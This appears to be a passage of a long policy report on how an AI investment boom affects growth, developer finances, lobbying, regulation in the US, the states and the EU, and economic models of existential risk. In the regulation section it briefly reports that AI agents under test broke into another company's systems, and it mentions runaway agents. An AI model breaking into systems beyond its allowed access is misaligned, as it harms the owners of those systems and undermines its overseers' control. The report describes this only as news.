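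Warsh estimated that AI was driving over half of the growth in US business investment, but it also seems to be crowding out other investment. The National Memo reports that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that real spending on equipment other than computers has barely risen in two years. Warsh found in August that banks were lending on fairly easy terms, so credit was not the main obstacle at first. Competition for builders and chips fits the evidence better, although tariffs and the war with Iran could also have discouraged other firms from investing.

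### What developers earn

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* attributes a substantial part of its losses to accounting changes. Some of its debt can convert into shares, so the recorded liability grows when the company becomes more valuable, even though no cash has been paid out. Operating results, a better guide to the business, went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

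The greater risk in the filing is Anthropic's commitment to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

OpenAI's revenue is less certain because the company has not published its accounts. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one unnamed person. Press reports first put OpenAI's annualised revenue for September at nearly $70 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) explains that the higher figure came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, which keep about 16% of the money, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by 12, so it can overstate a year's revenue if sales later fall.

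Together, the two developers earned about $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion a year. If all of the $730 billion of capex in 2026 went on equipment that lasts five years, that equipment would need to earn about $183 billion a year after running costs. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, since buildings outlast chips and many other customers use the data centres. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Google and Microsoft was about $39 billion higher in the quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion a year, though some of it came from AI developers spending money they had raised from investors. AI already has paying customers, but it will need many more to justify this investment.

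### Firms that use AI

Most firms don't train models or build data centres. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The US Census Bureau found that only about 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, partly because it surveys many more small businesses.

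The pattern is similar for profits. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39% reported any effect on company-wide profit, and that effect was usually small.

Bottlenecks slow individual firms too. An insurer gains little from writing claim letters in a minute if each claim still waits five days for a manager's approval. Changing who approves claims means retraining staff and perhaps taking on new legal risks.

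Competition can also prevent AI's gains from showing up in profits. Suppose several accountancy firms charge $1,000 for a tax return that costs them $900 to prepare. AI cuts the cost to $600, so the first firm to use it makes $400 on each return instead of $100. When its rivals catch up, they may bid the price down to $700. Customers then save $300 per return, while each firm makes $100 again. Profits could therefore stay weak even if productivity jumped. For now, the likelier explanation for weak profits is that firms make little use of AI, because national statistics also show little productivity gain.

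Firms that need fewer people often start by not replacing those who leave. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, 2025), which uses the records of about 62 million American workers, found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. Managers can also reduce staff too much. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, but began recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered.

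Whether a firm hires or fires depends on its sales as well as its productivity. If output per worker rises by 10%, the firm needs about 5% more staff when sales rise by 15%, but about 6% fewer when sales rise by only 3%. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in a year, even though it says Claude now writes over 90% of the contributions to its code. Microsoft is cutting 4,800 jobs and has offered voluntary departure to as many as 60,000 people, while Google's workforce grew by 7.7%, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Microsoft's cuts may be due as much to the cost of data centres as to AI doing the work.

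### How a useful technology can ruin investors

Railways transformed Britain, but many of their investors lost money. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845. Buyers often paid only a small deposit, and the companies could demand the rest as construction went on. Share prices were falling by the end of 1845, but in 1846 Parliament approved more than 250 further railway bills. Companies then demanded the remaining payments, which forced many shareholders to sell. By 1850, shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, even though the network had grown from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000 in six years.

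American telecoms companies repeated the mistake in the late 1990s. They borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, encouraged by a popular claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it doubled about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate but only 16-fold at the rate they found. Engineers also learned to send far more data through each fibre. Prices collapsed, and by 2002 Global Crossing and WorldCom were bankrupt. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lost both sales and loans, because they had lent customers the money to buy their products. Internet companies later made good use of the cheap cable.

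AI suppliers are financing their customers too. JM Financial reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia could lose a large customer and have to cover OpenAI's rent. Suppliers including Nvidia also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company went public in November, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

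Optimists point out that customers are using the new data centres, whereas much of the fibre lay unused in 2001. But chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades. After an AI bust, the buildings and power lines would still be useful, but anyone who bought the chips at a discount would get much less from them.

Nobody can reliably say whether the bust has begun. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) cites a study of 170 years of Economist articles, which put the chance that American shares were in a bubble at the end of September as high as 97%. The study also found that the articles implied an average 20% chance of a crash within six months, but crashes followed about 6% of the time.

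### The Citrini scare

Investors could also lose money because AI worked too well. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, firms replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other firms respond to falling sales by buying more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38% from a peak in October 2026. The memo uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households.

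But firms will stop producing that output if nobody buys it. Suppose $1 trillion a year moves from wages to profits. If workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and shareholders spend 40, consumer spending falls by $500 billion, or 1.7% of a $30 trillion economy. GDP can keep growing if firms invest the difference or the government spends it, and lower interest rates would help. A shortfall in demand is possible, but only if investment weakens and policymakers react slowly.

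The S&P 500 fell by about 1% the next day. American Express and the delivery company DoorDash each fell by around 7%. Those two falls are the most credibly linked to the memo, because it had described both companies as victims and financial reporters made the connection at the time. IBM fell 13%, but Anthropic had just announced that Claude could help modernise the old computer code that many IBM customers depend on. President Trump had also announced a new worldwide tariff over the weekend. Software shares had dropped earlier in the year after Anthropic added legal and sales tools to Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work.

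American shares peaked in October 2026, as in the story. But unemployment was low, consumers were still spending, and investors were worried about the cost of building AI rather than a collapse in spending.

### Money and political influence

A boom would give AI companies more money to spend on politics and give politicians more reason to listen to them. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI campaign spending in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

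NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by the group's own figures, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a lower CNBC count of about $78.5 million, which covers only federal candidates and filings up to 20 October. The crypto industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

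The results don't show that the spending had much effect. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many were in safe seats. Public First's won 10 of 17. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First's side spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future's side spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost 39% to 35%. Both networks then spent little on competitive races in the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the networks cut back once they saw how unpopular AI and data centres were.

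The companies could afford to spend far more. The four largest builders spend $730 billion a year on capital expenditure, which means they spend as much in an hour and a half as both networks spent on the whole campaign.

AI companies' economic weight may matter more than their donations. A government that slowed construction could reduce growth within months, and falling share prices would hurt people who have never chosen to invest in AI. By one estimate, index funds may have bought up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of the year, which would mean many ordinary pensions held its shares. In late October, progressives in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution opposing any bailout of AI companies if the boom collapsed.

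## Would governments regulate AI more or less?

A jump in growth would raise the economic cost of strict AI rules, because every delay would mean more lost output. It would also give more people, including workers whose jobs had disappeared, a reason to want strict rules. Governments loosened some AI rules and tightened others in 2025 and 2026, before any such jump. They mostly cited the growth or technological lead they hoped for when loosening rules, and AI's dangers when tightening them.

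### The case for looser rules

Suppose AI could raise growth in a $30 trillion economy from 2% to 4%, and a rule delays this by a month. Annual output would then be about $50 billion lower than without the rule for as long as the boom lasts. If AI could raise growth to 10%, annual output would be about $200 billion lower.

A fixed delay reduces output much less than slower growth does. If a government spends 30 days reviewing every new model, the economy stays about a month behind but grows just as fast. A rule that cut growth from 4% to 3% would leave the economy 9% smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Opponents of regulation therefore have a stronger case against rules that permanently slow progress than against short reviews.

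Governments might also come to rely on tax revenue from AI. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate for AI as a whole was only $400 billion, so CCIA must be assuming a much bigger boost. But even an inflated forecast can influence policy once a government has budgeted for the money.

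The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that the administration's deregulation across the whole economy could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to US growth for two decades. Loosening AI rules can account for only part of that gain.

A booming industry also gains influence through political donations and the pension funds that own its shares. It does not always push for looser rules. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that complicated rules can entrench dominant firms, which find it easier to comply. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million.

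Finally, competition with other countries may discourage regulation. A government that believes a rival will build the same systems anyway may think that slowing its own developers would cost money without making anyone safer. This argument would be most persuasive if the rival was close behind, most households were gaining from AI, and few people had been hurt by it.

### The case for tighter rules

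Legislators would find it hard to ignore a technology that doubled the growth rate. People who lost work would have a common complaint, and doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals already have organisations that know how to lobby. Participants in the IMF exercise that Barhoumi and colleagues describe expected more political resistance in rich countries, where AI can do more of people's work.

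If a few companies collected most of the gains, they would be obvious targets for new taxes and antitrust cases. Antitrust action is slow. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, but the Supreme Court did not break up Standard Oil until 1911. Antitrust action also might not make AI safer, since splitting a frontier developer in two would reduce its market power but add another competitor in the race to release new models.

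Richer governments can afford more oversight, but money is probably not the main obstacle even now, since a safety agency with a budget of $3 billion a year would cost 0.01% of a $30 trillion economy. Hiring would probably be harder, because the agency would need people who understand the most capable models, and AI companies would be using their profits from the boom to bid for the same people.

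Governments are most likely to tighten rules after an incident with clear victims, or if many voters lose work and can see that AI is the reason. They could also loosen some rules while tightening others. In November 2026, the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the federal permitting process and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

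### Washington, from a race to a voluntary accord

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration wrote that America was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). That month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit those laws another way, by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court and denying some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president can't override state laws by himself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

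The Trump administration began to change its approach to AI in 2026 because of what new models could do. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the administration had left AI alone until it reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, Trump was due to sign an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine advanced models before release. He called off the signing and said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and other countries (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

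Lobbying also contributed. PPC Land (2026) reports that the delay followed pushback from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes Sacks as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's stated purpose was to check for national security risks, but developers could choose not to take part, as Newsday (2026) notes. The government kept the details of the review confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump to publish them.

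In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Vice President JD Vance praised the decision to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

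On 3 December, the White House and the companies set deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an outside auditor and announce a process for preventing its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. The companies have promised to meet these deadlines, but the law doesn't require them to.

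### What Congress might add

The leading bill in Congress began as a draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

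After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws stricter than the federal one. She may also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Other Democrats want to go much further, with a bill that Crowell & Moring say would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a new safety agency.

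Democrats can pass few of these bills alone. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A serious incident might persuade that many. Without one, a narrower law that Trump would sign seems more likely.

### American states and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, partly because he thought it could hold back innovation. In September 2025, he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, and blamed the federal government for failing to act. Both laws aim to prevent catastrophes, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

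Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. In August 2025, it banned AI systems from providing therapy, and the state's professional regulator said this would protect therapists' jobs as well as patients. Since January 2026, it has also barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

States have loosened rules too. In May 2026, Colorado replaced a broad AI law before it took effect, while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

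The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The EU postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The European Commission, which proposed the delay, said that technical standards were late and that it wanted to reduce the burden on firms. But the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026, and it can now demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide sales.

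Governments rarely say that they changed a rule because of lobbying, so the table separates the reasons they gave from other likely influences.

| Decision | Direction | Stated reason | Other likely influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against state AI laws, December 2025 | looser | innovation and the AI race | industry lobbying |
| US order on model reviews, June 2026 | tighter, but voluntary | national security | lobbying, which shortened the review |
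| White House accord, September 2026 | tighter, but voluntary | control of AI systems | the summer's incidents |
| California's safety law, September 2025 | tighter | risk of catastrophe | lobbying against the stricter 2024 bill |
| New York's safety law, December 2025 | tighter | risk of catastrophe, no federal law | industry lobbying for a milder law |
| Illinois's therapy ban, August 2025 | tighter | patients' safety and therapists' jobs | reports of harmful chatbot advice |
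| EU delay of high-risk rules, July 2026 | looser | late standards and costs to firms | industry lobbying |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | tighter | risks from the most capable models | the arrival of ChatGPT while the EU was writing the law |

None of these decisions was a reaction to measured growth. A modest jump in growth might not change this pattern much, since it could take years to show clearly in the statistics. In the meantime, governments would keep reacting to forecasts, lobbying and incidents.

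### Why institutions may fall behind

Cunningham and colleagues examine when AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. Better AI helps people improve algorithms, which produce better AI. Progress keeps accelerating this way only if each improvement raises research productivity enough to bring the next one sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for the acceleration to be self-sustaining, each point AI gains on an Epoch AI index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That works out at about 9% a point, compounded, so on these rough numbers the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but they also think the gain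 per point has been rising.

Faster AI progress does not make legislatures work faster. At a December 2026 debate, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected to overriding state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which would mean about 35-fold growth in three years. More recent estimates put the doubling time nearer four months, which would mean about 500-fold growth over the same period.

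Regulation can also weaken without anybody changing the law. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. If better algorithms keep making models about three times more efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold using about 1/27 of the computing power. The law would not cover that developer unless somebody had lowered the threshold.

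Fast change is also harder on workers. Suppose AI eliminates 300,000 jobs in an occupation of a million people, 30,000 of whom retire each year. Employers can make the cut over ten years through retirements alone, but if they make it over two years, they have to dismiss 240,000 people, and the government has to help them all at about the same time.

If the law fell behind AI, regulation would usually be looser in practice, because companies could do anything the law did not yet cover. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to take control of institutions. Emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act would let officials act faster, but officials could also use them to reward or punish particular companies.

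### Rivalry between countries

In a January 2026 report, the Council of Economic Advisers suggested that AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI from 2013 to 2024, compared with roughly $50 billion across the EU. The US also has about 74% of the world's AI computing power, though that figure comes from a dataset covering only 10% to 20% of the total.

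The report's evidence that deregulation created the American lead is weak. The EU's AI Act came into force only in late 2024, so it can't explain an investment gap that had been growing since 2013, though older privacy rules may have contributed. The report's figures also show that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew 2.5% a year on average, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich countries. But these cover late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, before the partnership existed.

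Still, the fear of falling behind expressed in the report is easier to justify if AI progress accelerates. The report cites a Microsoft estimate that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven countries with leading models, trailed the United States by only 11 months. An 11-month lag leaves a country with systems a third as capable if AI's abilities double every seven months, but only about a seventh as capable if they double every four months. Governments would then have more reason to avoid even short delays at home.

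Rivalry can also lead to stricter rules, as it has for exports of AI chips. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Then a scandal broke over Nvidia's ties to a customer suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. In November, the Commerce Department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House want to add chip limits to the annual defence bill. The stated reason for these restrictions is national security, and the scandal gave them momentum.

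The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel might stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Reporting incidents is much easier than agreeing to limit AI, because it doesn't require either country to slow down or let the other inspect its data centres.

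### Countries that buy AI

Most countries will buy their most capable AI from abroad. They can regulate how their own firms and hospitals use it, but have little control over how foreign developers train it. A developer that earns $5 million a year in a small country will probably leave if that country demands a $10 million safety audit. The EU can demand more because developers would lose far more revenue by leaving. Small countries could adopt common standards or accept each other's audits, so that a developer pays for only one.

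A country could also build its own model. The Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of training Grok 4, an xAI model released in July 2025, at about $490 million, which many governments could afford. But training costs have been growing 2.4-fold a year, and three more years at that rate would raise the cost to nearly $7 billion. A country could instead run a model that anyone can download for free. A foreign company could not then cut off access, but nobody could recall the model if it proved dangerous.

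Importing countries also have reasons to keep some rules. Barhoumi and colleagues expect clear regulation to help attract investment. A hospital may also buy an AI system sooner if it knows who is liable for mistakes.

### Is faster growth the wrong aim?

Most of the arguments above depend on the assumption that growth is worth having. Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop pursuing it and aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* applies this view to AI, arguing that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that growth uses more energy and materials even when technology becomes more efficient. If a data centre halves the electricity it uses for each answer, and people then ask three times as many questions, its total electricity use rises by 50%.

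The paper also treats growth as a safety problem. Companies competing for profit have reasons to release AI quickly and neglect its risks, and AI built in such an economy might learn to pursue endless growth. The paper proposes capping resource use, treating AI as a shared resource, and favouring AI tools that people control over agents that act on their own.

Defenders of growth reply that higher incomes pay for medical research, pensions and cleaner energy. In surveys, people in richer countries report being more satisfied with their lives, even among countries that are already well off, although each extra dollar matters less. Growth does not always bring more pollution. Britain has roughly halved the greenhouse gas emissions produced within its borders since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80%, though part of the fall came from moving factories abroad. A country that gave up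 growth while its rivals did not might also come to depend on AI those rivals built.

The post-growth argument is most convincing about companies' incentives, since a developer in a hurry may well cut corners. It is weaker on the idea that AI would learn to pursue growth, because developers train models on text and particular tasks, not on GDP. Giving up on growth would not end the race to build AI, since governments would still want it for their armies. A government that wanted a boom could still adopt some of the paper's proposals, such as a cap on data centres' emissions.

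## Would work on AI safety gain or lose?

A jump in growth could give AI safety work more money but less time. Safety work here means the research, testing, monitoring and security intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Growth would make people richer, and richer people usually pay more to avoid dying. It would also make each week of delay more expensive for AI developers. Economists have modelled how much safety a society should want as it gets richer. The best evidence on how developers behave comes from 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all withheld something.

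### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Suppose the technology raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, which is about six times the roughly $40,000 each consumes in a year. Jones therefore treats a 1% chance of losing all future life as being as bad as a permanent 6% cut in consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so society should use the AI.

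It should stop once people are rich enough. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. When a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, a 1% risk cancels out the benefit of the growth. How soon that happens depends on θ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value and also links growth to interest rates.

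If θ is 2, the ratio in Jones's model is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The ratio starts at 6 and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth, that takes four and a half years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to about 4%. If θ is 1 (logarithmic utility), the ratio is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today. Society would then run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

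At a yearly risk of 2%, the cost starts at 12% and society should never begin, whichever value of θ is right. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, but they show how much the answer depends on the yearly risk, which nobody knows.

In a second version of the model, society can either keep growing at 2% a year or adopt AI and face a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk it should accept.

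| θ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk of extinction. Better medicine justifies much more risk because it gives people extra years of life, the same thing extinction would take away. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

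Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If θ is 2 and AI would bring infinite wealth, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the added weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. The second result is a poor guide to policy because it compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, when society could wait ten years to make AI safer and still get the cures. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced.

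A society that had already grown richer should be more cautious about taking further risks. If consumption doubled, the value of a year of life would rise from 6 years of consumption to 13 at θ = 2, but only to 6.7 at θ = 1. The same reasoning implies that people in poor countries, who have more to gain from higher consumption, would accept risks that people in rich countries would refuse.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to address a death risk of roughly 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. At the usual American value of $10 million per life saved, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is over 5%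 of GDP a year.

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI could be justified, even if people care nothing for future generations. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be $300 billion a year. A government should not simply spend what people would pay to remove the risk, because the money may not remove it. The estimate allows for this.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

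In Jones's model, a society that leaves AI alone is safe from it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, doubt that halting development is safe, because a society that stops still faces the dangers it already has, such as nuclear weapons and engineered germs. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of extinction is 39%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is 22%. If progress stops halfway, the annual risk continues indefinitely and extinction is eventually certain.

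That argument works only if technology becomes safer later on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could make it safer. In their main model,

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people keep for themselves instead of giving up for safety. In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the extra output, the yearly risk doubles. If they consume only as much as before, x falls to one half and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves. A growing society can therefore become safer without giving up anything it already had.

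A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, because it needs the consumption more. Risk rises with technology until people are rich enough to give up some consumption for safety, and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rose and then fell as countries developed. In their simulation, risk is about 0.1% a year today and keeps rising for another 25 years. The long-run chance of survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. If θ is 1 or less, risk never falls fast enough and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

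The argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, as may be true of training a new AI system. Doubling the speed of development halves the time it takes to reach a given level of technology, but it might also raise the yearly risk. If the yearly risk doubles, total risk stays the same, as Jones's model implies. If it quadruples, total risk doubles.

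Good policy could offset some of this, because people who see more danger at once take more precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates the benefit by letting one precaution cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases helps protect against a leak from any biological laboratory, whereas safety equipment has to be installed in each one. Checking AI models seems more like installing safety equipment, since evaluators have to test each new model.

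Their results also assume that protective technologies speed up as much as dangerous ones, which might not hold in an AI boom. If developers' models improved faster than the methods for controlling them, growth could raise total risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth makes an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), a later version of the paper, qualifies the claim in its abstract. The growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high, but growth above that rate increases risk. This does not imply that 10% growth would be safer than 2%. Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

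Finally, people's willingness to pay for safety protects them only if somebody acts on it. China's government acted on mine safety only after decades of rapid growth. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a reason people might want less protection than Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect: danger makes the future seem less worth investing in. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, there is only a 55% chance that anyone will be alive to benefit from a safety project that takes 30 years to work. At 0.1%, the chance is 97%. A boom that raised the danger could therefore make people both richer and more short-sighted. The paper proposes binding agreements that commit governments to long-term projects, including international coordination on AI safety.

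### Waiting in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that some firms could not return to the old technology after a disaster. For example, a school system that had rebuilt its teaching around chatbots might be unable to undo the change even after learning that it harmed pupils.

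In the paper's main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still coming, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. It is best to adopt the technology first where it would do least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. The old technology grows 2% a year. If the new one grows 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

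If it grows 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster also does more damage when it goes wrong, because the harm is proportional to its power. And if output will grow quickly for a very long time, starting a little later loses only a small part of the total. The result depends on the damage being large, as the abstract of the published article, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, states.

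Unregulated firms would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the harm it causes. Suppose a firm expects to gain $10 million from an AI system that will do $15 million of expected damage, $4 million of it to the firm itself. The firm would adopt the system because it expects to come out $6 million ahead, even though society would lose $5 million. A tax equal to the $11 million of damage to others would deter it. Since few governments could calculate such a tax for every industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous uses for a set period and allowing it elsewhere.

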